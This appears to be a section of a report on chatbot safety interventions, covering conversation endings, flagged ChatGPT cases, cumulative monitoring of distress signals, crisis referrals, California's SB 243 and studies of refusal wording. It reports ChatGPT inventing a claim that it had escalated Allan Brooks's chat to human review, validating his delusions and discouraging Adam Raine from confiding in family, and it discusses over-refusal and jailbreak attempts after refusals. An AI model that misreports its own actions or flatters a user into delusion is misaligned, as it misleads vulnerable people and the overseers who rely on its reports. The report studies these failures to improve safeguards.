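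### Claude can end a conversation itself

Anthropic took a different approach in August 2025, when it let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its chat apps. The model itself makes the decision, so this is closer to a refusal than to a guardrail block.

Anthropic intended Claude's ability to end chats for rare, extreme cases, such as repeated requests for sexual content involving children or for information that would enable mass violence. Claude was supposed to use it only after several attempts to redirect the user had failed, or when the user asked it to.

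Part of the reason was the model's possible welfare. Anthropic said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, but wanted to take easy precautions in case it did. In tests before its release, Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. It also tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

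This behaviour is weak evidence of experience, because a model trained to avoid harmful tasks and to write like a person might behave the same way without feeling anything. The case for the precaution is that it causes little inconvenience. Few users ever encounter it, and those who do can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A paused Claude Fable 5 chat also continues after an edit, but an outside classifier causes that pause.

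| | ChatGPT: child abuse material | ChatGPT: fixation on violence | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | OpenAI's checks | Undisclosed automated system | The chatbot's own model |
| Immediate effect | Chat removed, access paused for 24 hours | Chat ends | Chat accepts no new messages |
| When the user can start again | After the pause | Probably at once, unless OpenAI pauses the account | At once |
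| Effect of repeated cases | Longer restrictions, closure or a report | Possible temporary pause | None from the ending itself |

Letting users restart easily makes sense if the purpose is to protect the model, because neither a new chat nor one that continues from before the abuse contains the abusive messages. But ending a chat does little to stop a user who can easily restart and keeps asking for something dangerous. Anthropic has to rely on its classifiers and account restrictions to stop such users, while OpenAI combines ending the chat and penalizing the account in one system.

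### Ending a chat with someone in distress

A person who keeps writing about violence may be in a crisis, and ending the chat takes away their conversation partner at a bad moment. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, have unwanted thoughts about hurting a relative and repeatedly ask for reassurance that they won't do it. A classifier could easily label these messages as fixation. If ChatGPT suddenly ends the chat, the person may take it as confirmation that they are dangerous.

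Anthropic made an exception for such situations, telling Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI's plan is nearly the opposite, because it treats an apparent wish to seriously harm another person as one reason to end a chat. The two rules don't quite contradict each other, since someone can fixate on violence for months without being about to act. But in an urgent case, ChatGPT may end a conversation that Claude should continue.

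The argument for ending a chat is that the chat itself may be making things worse. A chatbot that answers every message can help someone return to the same grievance for hours and may agree with too much of what they say. A friend might get tired of the subject or call for help. Ending the chat automatically sets a limit that the chatbot otherwise lacks. OpenAI says it is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on these interventions, but it has published no results showing that ending a chat calms people down.

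Another objection to ending chats is that the company has less chance to notice a real threat, especially if the person moves to a service with weaker checks. This objection is less persuasive if nobody would have read the chat in time. OpenAI's small review team could not keep up with disturbing messages, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Still, an operator should save enough of an ended chat for a reviewer to assess the danger later.

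The reThink trial shows that even a warning can cause distress. Scanlan and colleagues found that several callers to the helpline were panicking after a single warning, afraid that they were on a watch list or would go to prison. Others were angry and wanted the staff to remove the message from their screens. Some wanted help to change their behaviour, including people who called more than once, so removing the warning to spare everyone distress would also have removed a prompt to seek that help.

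A referral is also useful only if somebody answers. Use of the reThink chatbot peaked at 10 p.m., when the helpline was closed. The helpline took calls until 9 p.m. from Monday to Thursday and until 5 p.m. on Friday, and took none at weekends. The researchers suggested longer hours and a direct link from the chatbot to a human adviser. They also suggested adding a service such as the Samaritans, a British charity for people in emotional distress, because some users seemed to need help with depression or suicidal thoughts instead.

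The reThink chatbot handled unexpected messages poorly. About 80% of users pressed its buttons and generally got what they needed, but in the sample of conversations that the researchers could examine, about half of the typed exchanges went badly in some way. One person asked why they were attracted to young girls, a question the helpline exists to answer. A modern language model could respond much better, but only if the user can still send it messages.

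Automatically ending a chat can also harm victims of abuse. Someone describing their own childhood abuse may use many of the same words as someone looking for abuse material. If the system confuses the two, the victim gets a warning about illegal behaviour and loses the conversation in which they may have told their story for the first time. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond when people disclose abuse.

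Instead of closing a chat completely, an operator could stop discussing the dangerous subject but leave a limited chat open that only helps the user find support, with a phone number that works at that hour. OpenAI does part of this by keeping specialist support available during its 24-hour suspensions. People could try to use a limited chat to get around the rules, but a fixed set of replies would leave them little to exploit.

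## Long ChatGPT conversations that were flagged but not stopped

A flag protects users only if software or a person acts on it. Two long ChatGPT conversations from 2025 continued despite being flagged. In one, Allan Brooks spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. In the other, 16-year-old Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT for months before he died by suicide.

### Allan Brooks and the classifiers OpenAI had already built

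In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he had found a mathematical formula that could break the internet. It advised him to warn national security agencies. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how the chatbot also persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands.

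Adler then ran some of OpenAI's own classifiers on the conversation. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published them in March 2025 for studying the emotional well-being of ChatGPT users. They detect patterns in the chatbot's replies that a typical content policy doesn't prohibit, such as endorsing whatever the user feels. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. More than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness", Futurism reports.

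These percentages are striking, but they come from only 200 messages, a small part of the conversation, and chatbots also agree with users about everyday topics. An operator would need to know how often the same classifiers flag ordinary chats before using them to trigger alerts.

The flags also came months too late. OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect the problem, but it had called the project a first step and had not committed to using them in practice. As far as outsiders can tell, it was not running them in May, so it probably had no flags to act on.

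### ChatGPT's false claim that it had escalated the chat

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT answered that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later, it added that the chat was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

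ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot can't send a conversation to human reviewers or see whether an automatic check has flagged it. With only the conversation to work from, ChatGPT wrote what a user demanding an escalation would expect to read.

When a chatbot falsely says it has flagged a conversation, the message looks much like a real intervention. Brooks was sceptical and kept asking, but someone more trusting might have waited for a review that nobody had started. Adler mentions another distressed user, who died in April 2025 believing that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their own features and regularly testing whether they describe themselves honestly.

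Brooks next wrote to OpenAI's support team, offering full transcripts and warning that other people might be harmed. The team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. The second was a general message about chatbots making mistakes. Brooks tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but had no more success. Adler is sympathetic to the support staff, who receive a huge number of questions and often aren't trained to help users in crisis. Still, a detailed complaint from the person affected is much better evidence than a classifier's score, and support should have prioritized it.

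### The Raine family's lawsuit

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and history. According to PolitiFact, he began to confide in it, writing in March, "You're my only friend, to be honest." He died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

The suit alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm content, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It says flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Fortune (2025) reports the family's central claim that the systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them because OpenAI put continued use ahead of Adam's safety.

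If the counts are right, the choice of threshold can't explain why nothing stopped the chats. Even a threshold of 0.9 would have given OpenAI 23 chances to act. Any one of them could have been a false alarm, but it is much less likely that all of them were.

One explanation is that nobody was assigned to look for these conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* and found that in early 2025 the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. An automatic system can score every message and still have no effect if no team searches the database where the scores are stored.

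### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025, arguing that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI has also argued that users who came to harm, including Adam, were breaching its terms of service, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), first published in The Observer.

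The family's count of 377 flags and OpenAI's count of 100 referrals could both be accurate. The referrals support OpenAI's claim that the product tried to help, but they also make it difficult to argue that the danger went unnoticed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT also discouraged Adam from telling his family what he intended, which would have undercut the advice to seek help. It will be harder for the court to decide what OpenAI should have done after dozens of referrals had changed nothing.

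The argument about terms of service is weaker from a design standpoint, because a rule against discussing self-harm gives the company a reason to intervene when its own system detects a breach. According to the suit, the company didn't intervene.

The case was still going on in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, and no ruling on the flags appears to have followed. More of the evidence may become public. OpenAI had submitted the transcripts under seal, but wrote in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

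Other suits followed, and in February 2026 the San Francisco court began handling a group of similar cases together, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Private plaintiffs brought five more complaints around the same time.

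### Why a message-by-message check misses a slow change

Unlike Adam's chats, Brooks's mostly lacked messages that a classifier could recognise individually. Telling a student "That's a remarkable insight" once or twice is harmless, but the same reply becomes dangerous when a person has heard it for three weeks and stopped checking the idea with anyone else.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an Anthropic-led study of real conversations, found a less obvious example. A chatbot wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, with exact wording, emojis and instructions on timing, across 50 to 100 or more exchanges in a single conversation. Help with one awkward message can be useful, but after a hundred the user may no longer be conducting the relationship. An output check would still have had no reason to stop any of the replies.

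Two researchers told Psychiatric Times (2026) that a chatbot may respond well to the first mention of suicidal thoughts and then become more accommodating as the user pushes back. A test that sends one prompt and grades one answer can't detect this change. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. GPT-5, released that August, was better at recognising mental health problems, but Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped test it, said it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

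An outside classifier that reads each message separately gives the 300th message in a chat the same score as if it were the first, so the classifier gets neither better nor worse as the chat gets longer.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers a more suitable set of 28 labels for what the user and the chatbot each do in a message. A language model can apply them to a whole chat log. In the paper's logs, the chatbot usually acknowledged users' feelings when they disclosed suicidal thoughts, but it encouraged violent thoughts in about a third of cases. Labeling both sides of the conversation lets an operator see whether the chatbot is resisting or reinforcing a belief.

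### Adding up scores over a conversation

A system can build strong evidence by counting weak signs across a conversation. Suppose a classifier finds mild signs of trouble in 10% of messages in ordinary chats and 30% in chats where the user is getting worse. Acting on a single sign wouldn't work, because nearly every ordinary chat of 100 messages contains at least one.

Now suppose the system acts only when at least 20 of the 100 messages show a mild sign. If the messages are independent, it would catch about 99% of the worsening chats and wrongly flag about 0.2% of the ordinary ones. The classifier is unchanged, but the system now uses its results for all 100 messages.

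A simple running total has a flaw, which is that it punishes long conversations. An ordinary chat of 300 messages would contain about 30 mild signs and pass the limit of 20 for no good reason. Factories solved a similar problem decades ago when they wanted to notice a machine slowly going out of adjustment. Their method, the cumulative sum, subtracts a normal amount in each period and never lets the total fall below zero:

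*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *n*ₜ − *k*).

Here *n*ₜ is the number of flagged messages in week *t*, *k* is the number the operator tolerates per week, and *C*ₜ is the running total. The table uses *k* = 5 and invented counts for a user whose chats get steadily darker.

| Week | Flagged messages | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 21 |

If the operator sets the limit at 20, the system responds in week five. A user with a steady four flags a week would never reach that limit, even after a year. This method is good at detecting changes like the rise alleged in the Raine suit, from two or three flags a week to more than 20. But no operator should wait five weeks to respond to one clear statement of intent to self-harm, so the system has to check single messages as well as the total.

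The figures of 99% and 0.2% are also too optimistic for real traffic, where false flags cluster. A novelist writing about a bereaved family could produce mild warning signs in 30% of messages for months, and adding up the scores would only make the error look more certain. A high total should therefore trigger a closer look rather than an automatic penalty.

The operator must also connect separate chats from the same account to follow someone for weeks. It could store the weekly counts without the text, which would intrude less on privacy, though a record of how troubled someone seemed each week is still sensitive.

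It also matters whose messages drew the flags. Adler's test flagged ChatGPT's replies, not anything Brooks had done wrong, so suspending his account over those flags would have been unfair. When a chatbot's replies draw many flags, the sensible response is to change how it behaves.

### Checks that run after the reply

A check can run after the chatbot has sent its reply. It can then use a slower model and read the whole conversation without making the user wait. It can't take back the latest reply, but it can change what happens at the next message, which is usually soon enough for a problem that builds up over weeks.

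Anthropic's self-assessment, in which Claude rates the conversation it has just had, is a check of this kind. Zhang and colleagues designed it to find misuse, so it might be better or worse at recognising a user who is losing touch with reality.

A model is likely to have particular trouble spotting delusions in a conversation it took part in. A chatbot that has spent three weeks praising a formula may well rate the chat as a productive discussion of mathematics. ChatGPT did call Brooks's chat a high-severity incident, but only after Brooks had said that something was badly wrong.

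Newer models may be less prone to this. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at the City University of New York, tested five chatbots in simulated conversations with an increasingly delusional user. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe, and became safer as the conversation went on because the extra context helped them recognise that the user was in crisis. A model that resists the delusion can therefore use a long history as evidence, but for the other three it would be safer to have a different model do the rating.

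### The people who read the flagged chats

Some flags go to a human reviewer, who can consider context that a score leaves out. OpenAI's review team was overstretched, with millions of messages to cover. One former member told the Pulitzer Center that the work felt like reading people's diaries for a living.

Better detection alone would not have helped these users, because a rough calculation shows that it would flag far more cases than a small team could review. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose OpenAI checked each user once a week with a tool as accurate as Anthropic's self-assessment, which had a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The tool would correctly flag about 437,000 people and wrongly flag about 8 million. If each case took ten minutes to read, OpenAI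 would need roughly 35,000 full-time reviewers. A team of 20 could read about 4,800 cases a week, or one in every 1,750 flagged.

For a small team, the order of the queue matters more than its length, so the urgency rating is probably the most useful part of self-assessment. Few high-priority cases went unflagged in Anthropic's test, but reviewers would also need to know how many of the cases at the top of the queue belong there.

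OpenAI has said that its estimate of 560,000 may change significantly, and members of the company's well-being council told The Observer that they didn't know how the company had arrived at it.

Human review also means that strangers read people's private messages, and not only for safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. A worker grading answers for quality has a different task from a safety reviewer, and may have no way to reach the user. Users who learn that humans read some chats might still reasonably assume that someone would notice a crisis.

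### Routing sensitive chats to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. The switch can improve the answer, because the reasoning model should respond more carefully to a distressed user. Anthropic's fallback for Claude Fable 5 instead moves a flagged request to a model that knows less about dangerous subjects.

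Nicholls's results suggest that this could help a great deal, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in the same kind of conversation. The earlier gain with GPT-5 was smaller. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people* cites OpenAI's figure that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so up to three quarters of them could have remained.

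Routing also depends on detecting that a message is sensitive. If the router checks each message separately, it will send a sudden cry for help to the better model but leave someone like Brooks, who was excited and not obviously distressed, with the flattering model. A running total across the conversation could trigger the switch instead.

Some users don't want the more careful model, GPT-5. Many found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, users protested, and the company brought it back for paying subscribers before withdrawing it in February 2026. The people most attached to a model that agrees with everything may be those who most need a different one, so letting users switch back freely would weaken the protection.

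### Crisis referrals and alerts

The most common response to a flag for self-harm is to show the user where to find help. Anthropic uses a classifier in Claude's app to scan active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and point the user to support. In tests by Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews technology for families, Claude offered a way to call or text a crisis line directly and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject.

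A referral leaves the conversation open, so a mistaken flag does the user very little harm and the operator can set a low threshold. This is an advantage over OpenAI's automatic ending of some chats. But a referral relies on the person in difficulty to seek help, and Adam Raine reportedly saw more than 100 of them. After referrals have failed many times, trying something else is better than repeating them.

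Referrals also suit sudden crises better than slow ones. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found that users who develop delusions tend to start with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot and only later reach a loop of validation. A user can go through all of these stages without mentioning suicide. A self-harm classifier might never have flagged Brooks's conversation, and even if it had, he would have had little reason to call a suicide line.

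An alert sent to someone else doesn't depend on the user being willing to act. OpenAI introduced alerts for parents whose children indicate plans to harm themselves, but these can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered one report of such failures in October. The same month, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described tests by Common Sense Media in which the guardrails of ChatGPT's version for teenagers did not work as promised. Parents who rely on alerts may watch their children less closely, so alerts that often fail could be worse than no alerts.

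### What California's SB 243 requires

California made some of these measures compulsory with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions, but exempts some bots, such as those used only for customer service. An operator may let its chatbot talk to users only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must also publish the protocol and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

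If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 would have applied only partly to the two conversations. Adam Raine was a minor who wrote about suicide, so he falls within the law's main concern if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot and OpenAI knew his age. But OpenAI says ChatGPT already gave him the required referral more than 100 times. The rules on suicide would not have helped Brooks, an adult with a delusion about mathematics. The law doesn't require operators to add up scores over a conversation, have a person read flagged chats, or stop a chat after repeated flags.

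From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. That total won't measure whether anyone got help. More than 100 referrals to one teenager would count the same as one referral each to that many people.

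## How users react to being refused: experiments on the wording

An operator can reword an intervention message in minutes, without retraining a classifier or letting more violations through. Most experiments on wording concern refusals by the chatbot's own model rather than blocks by a guardrail, but in both cases the user gets a short message instead of an answer.

### An experiment with five kinds of reply

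In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States each rate eight replies from a simulated chatbot. The study's 20 questions all looked harmless but touched on dangerous topics, offensive language, false information or privacy.

Each question came with a role that made the motive clear. For "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?", the harmless role was a relative recovering family photos and messages, and the hostile role was someone who wanted to expose another person's private conversations.

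For some participants, the chatbot answered the harmless roles fully and refused the hostile ones. For the others, it did the reverse. Everyone saw four full answers and one example of each of four refusal styles, which GPT-4o had written in advance:

- A flat refusal gave no reason.
- A refusal with a reason explained why the chatbot would not help.
- A redirection declined the request but offered related, safer information.
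- A general answer left out any usable details and never mentioned refusing.

Participants rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the difference between each style's average rating and that of a full answer.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
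| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| General information only | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Satisfaction averaged about 5.5 for full answers, which puts general information at about 4.1 and flat refusals at about 2.1. Compared with a flat refusal, giving a reason raised transparency ratings by 1.5 points but helpfulness ratings by only 0.6, probably because the user still had no answer.

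General information did best on every measure, but this may be partly because it hid the refusal. The researchers had told GPT-4o to make these replies look cooperative while keeping them deliberately vague, so some participants may not have noticed the omission. The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 drew complaints for much the same reason. The study didn't test a more honest version that gives general information and states what it leaves out. Redirection, which makes the refusal explicit, scored far lower, though it also moved away from the question.

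### How much the user's motive matters

The style of the reply mattered far more than the participant's role. Style explained 21.9% of the variation in participants' ratings of whether a reply was ethically appropriate, while role explained 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that good guardrails depend more on thoughtful refusals than on detecting intent.

The role had a tiny overall effect because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. People in hostile roles were about 0.3 points less satisfied with full answers than people in harmless roles, but about 0.7 points more satisfied with flat refusals and 0.6 points more satisfied with refusals that gave a reason. When the chatbot gave general information, the role made almost no difference. People with innocent reasons for asking therefore seem to mind an open refusal somewhat more.

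The paper reports the opposite, that people in hostile roles reacted worse to refusals. However, its statistical model has separate terms for the role, the reply, and whether the chatbot refused the right person. In this experiment, the role and the reply together determine whether the chatbot refused the right person, so the model can't separate the three effects. Adding the model's coefficients together for each group gives the differences above.

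Even if wording had a large effect on users' reactions, intent would still matter, because operators have to decide which requests to block. Participants preferred full answers even when playing hostile roles, but that preference doesn't justify giving hostile users full answers. Because participants were playing roles, they also lost nothing when the chatbot refused, and the researchers couldn't check how consistently they stayed in role.

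### When giving a reason helps

Giving a reason for a refusal may help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States an AI system's replies to 18 general questions. The system refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the other replies were correct and half were false.

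Some groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question." Others also saw a reason, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. When users were refused twice, adding a reason raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When they were refused four times, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

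Repetition could explain the difference, because participants who got four refusals saw each reason twice. If a stock reason loses its effect that quickly, it will do little for a nurse whose questions about overdoses trigger the same message every week. But these refusals were about uncertainty, and people may react differently to a reason that mentions a rule.

Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Users' dislike of a guardrail's messages is therefore not enough reason to relax it. Overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the groups, so a few disliked refusals may do little damage to a product's reputation.

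### Naming the rule and choosing the tone

Naming the broken rule could make a block easier to understand, but it could also sound like an accusation. None of these experiments tests a message that names only the rule, so the evidence is indirect.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people see two models' answers to the same question and choose the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons won 16%, and refusals for ethical reasons won 8%. Ethical refusals may do worse because users dislike a model judging their request, although the two kinds of refusal also respond to different questions.

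Longer ethical refusals won more often, with a win rate nine percentage points higher for an increase of one standard deviation in length. Long refusals often include reasons or alternatives, so padding a short one would probably not have the same effect. About 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to questions that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag. These refusals won 7% of the time, compared with 11% for refusals of flagged questions.

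Most current models pass judgement on the request when they refuse it. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason and 6% cited the company's rules. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, apologies fell from over 90% of refusals in early 2024 to at most 4% in early 2026.

The researchers point out that giving an ethical reason for a refusal blames the user, while citing a rule blames the company. They didn't test how users respond. Still, when a guardrail is often wrong, it seems wiser to say that an automatic check flagged the message than to call the request harmful.

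Giving a reason may matter more than a warmer tone. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologise for mistakes, found that its 162 participants generally preferred apologies with an explanation to stock or empathetic ones, though the best choice varied with the mistake. Apologising for a wrong answer is different from refusing to answer, however.

### Three messages for one blocked question

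Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks the relative's question about recovering deleted messages. The table lists three possible intervention messages, the style closest to each in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, and the average satisfaction with that style.

| Intervention message | Closest style | Satisfaction out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| "We can't answer this question." | Flat refusal | 2.1 |
| "Our automatic check flagged this question under privacy." | Refusal with a reason | 2.8 |
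| "We can't answer this question. Your phone maker's support site explains how to restore a backup." | Redirection | 2.8 |

The stock sentence should do worst. It doesn't tell the relative whether to rephrase the question, give up or report a mistake.

The figure for the second message is probably too high, because a category is less informative than a full reason. But the category still helps the relative, who could explain that the phone belongs to the family, though this might not change the classifier's decision.

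The third message should be more helpful than the second but less transparent, and it might also solve this relative's problem. Adding that a backup often contains deleted messages would bring it closer to the general-information style, which scored 4.1. A message that gives both the category and the next step might do better than a message that gives only one, but the experiment did not test that combination.

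### What a separate classifier can say

A guardrail often can't produce the third message. Llama Guard 4 returns only a category code, which is enough to choose among 14 prewritten texts, one for each category. But a text about phone backups would make no sense to an employer who asked how to check an applicant's degree, even if the classifier had flagged questions on both topics under privacy.

The message from a cloud platform can be even less specific. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports that Azure's filter blocked the question "How do I hunt down a human?" with an error message that cited "Azure OpenAI's content management policy" but not the part of it that applied. Li and colleagues describe such a block as in some ways a "maximally bare refusal", because it doesn't even come in the model's voice.

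An input check that stops a question before it reaches the model also rules out the general-information style, because the model has to write that kind of answer. When the check flags a borderline question, the operator could still pass it to the model with an instruction to answer only in general terms. For the most dangerous subjects, a preset reply like GOV.UK Chat's is safer, because the model might reveal too much.

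### What people do after a real refusal

Survey ratings of test refusals don't show whether users would leave, rephrase the question or try to get around the refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what users did in real conversations with 15 models. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a question in one chat and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

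Some models appeared in more than one dataset of conversations. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough results, seven showed a drop of 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect, so people can dislike a refusal and still continue the conversation.

The wording may affect behaviour too. With one version of GPT-4 Turbo, further messages fell by 16.6 percentage points after short refusals and by 9.6 after long ones. This fits the surveys, but the lengths were not assigned at random, and the questions that got short refusals may have been different.

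Continuing after a refusal can be a bad sign. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request, and 17.3% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 4.6% of messages after an answer. A user who leaves may have given up on something harmful, which is the aim of ChatGPT's deterrent warnings.

An operator that wants to test its messages should therefore measure more than whether people stay. It could show different wordings at random to users who were flagged by mistake and count how many get a useful answer within their next few messages. Reviewers would have to read a sample of chats to find the mistaken flags. Kireyev's figures can't replace such a test, because they come from research sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and they cover refusals by models rather than blocks by guardrails.

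### Explaining a block without helping an attacker

Explaining why a question was blocked can help an honest user fix it, but it can also help a hostile user disguise it. How much to explain therefore depends partly on who is likely to read the explanation. In the worked example at the start of the report, about 84% of flagged messages were harmless, so most people who saw an intervention message would be honest users. This favours explaining blocks on everyday subjects. The case is weaker for weapons, where one successful attack could do more harm than thousands of unexplained blocks.

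The risk also depends on which detail the refusal reveals. An attacker learns little from the category, because someone who asks for malware already knows the subject is malware. The flagged phrase or the classifier's score is much more useful, since the phrase shows the attacker what to change and the score shows whether a new wording is closer to passing. But the phrase is also what an honest user most needs when the problem is one odd sentence in a long document.

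Vague refusal messages only slow down an attacker who can keep trying different wordings, while an honest user is more likely to give up. It therefore makes sense to explain the refusal and limit repeated attempts. For example, the operator could name the category after the first flag and temporarily stop accepting similar requests after several more. This would still block honest users whose messages are repeatedly flagged by mistake, so the refusal should include a link to a form for reporting errors, which gives an attacker no information about how the check works.
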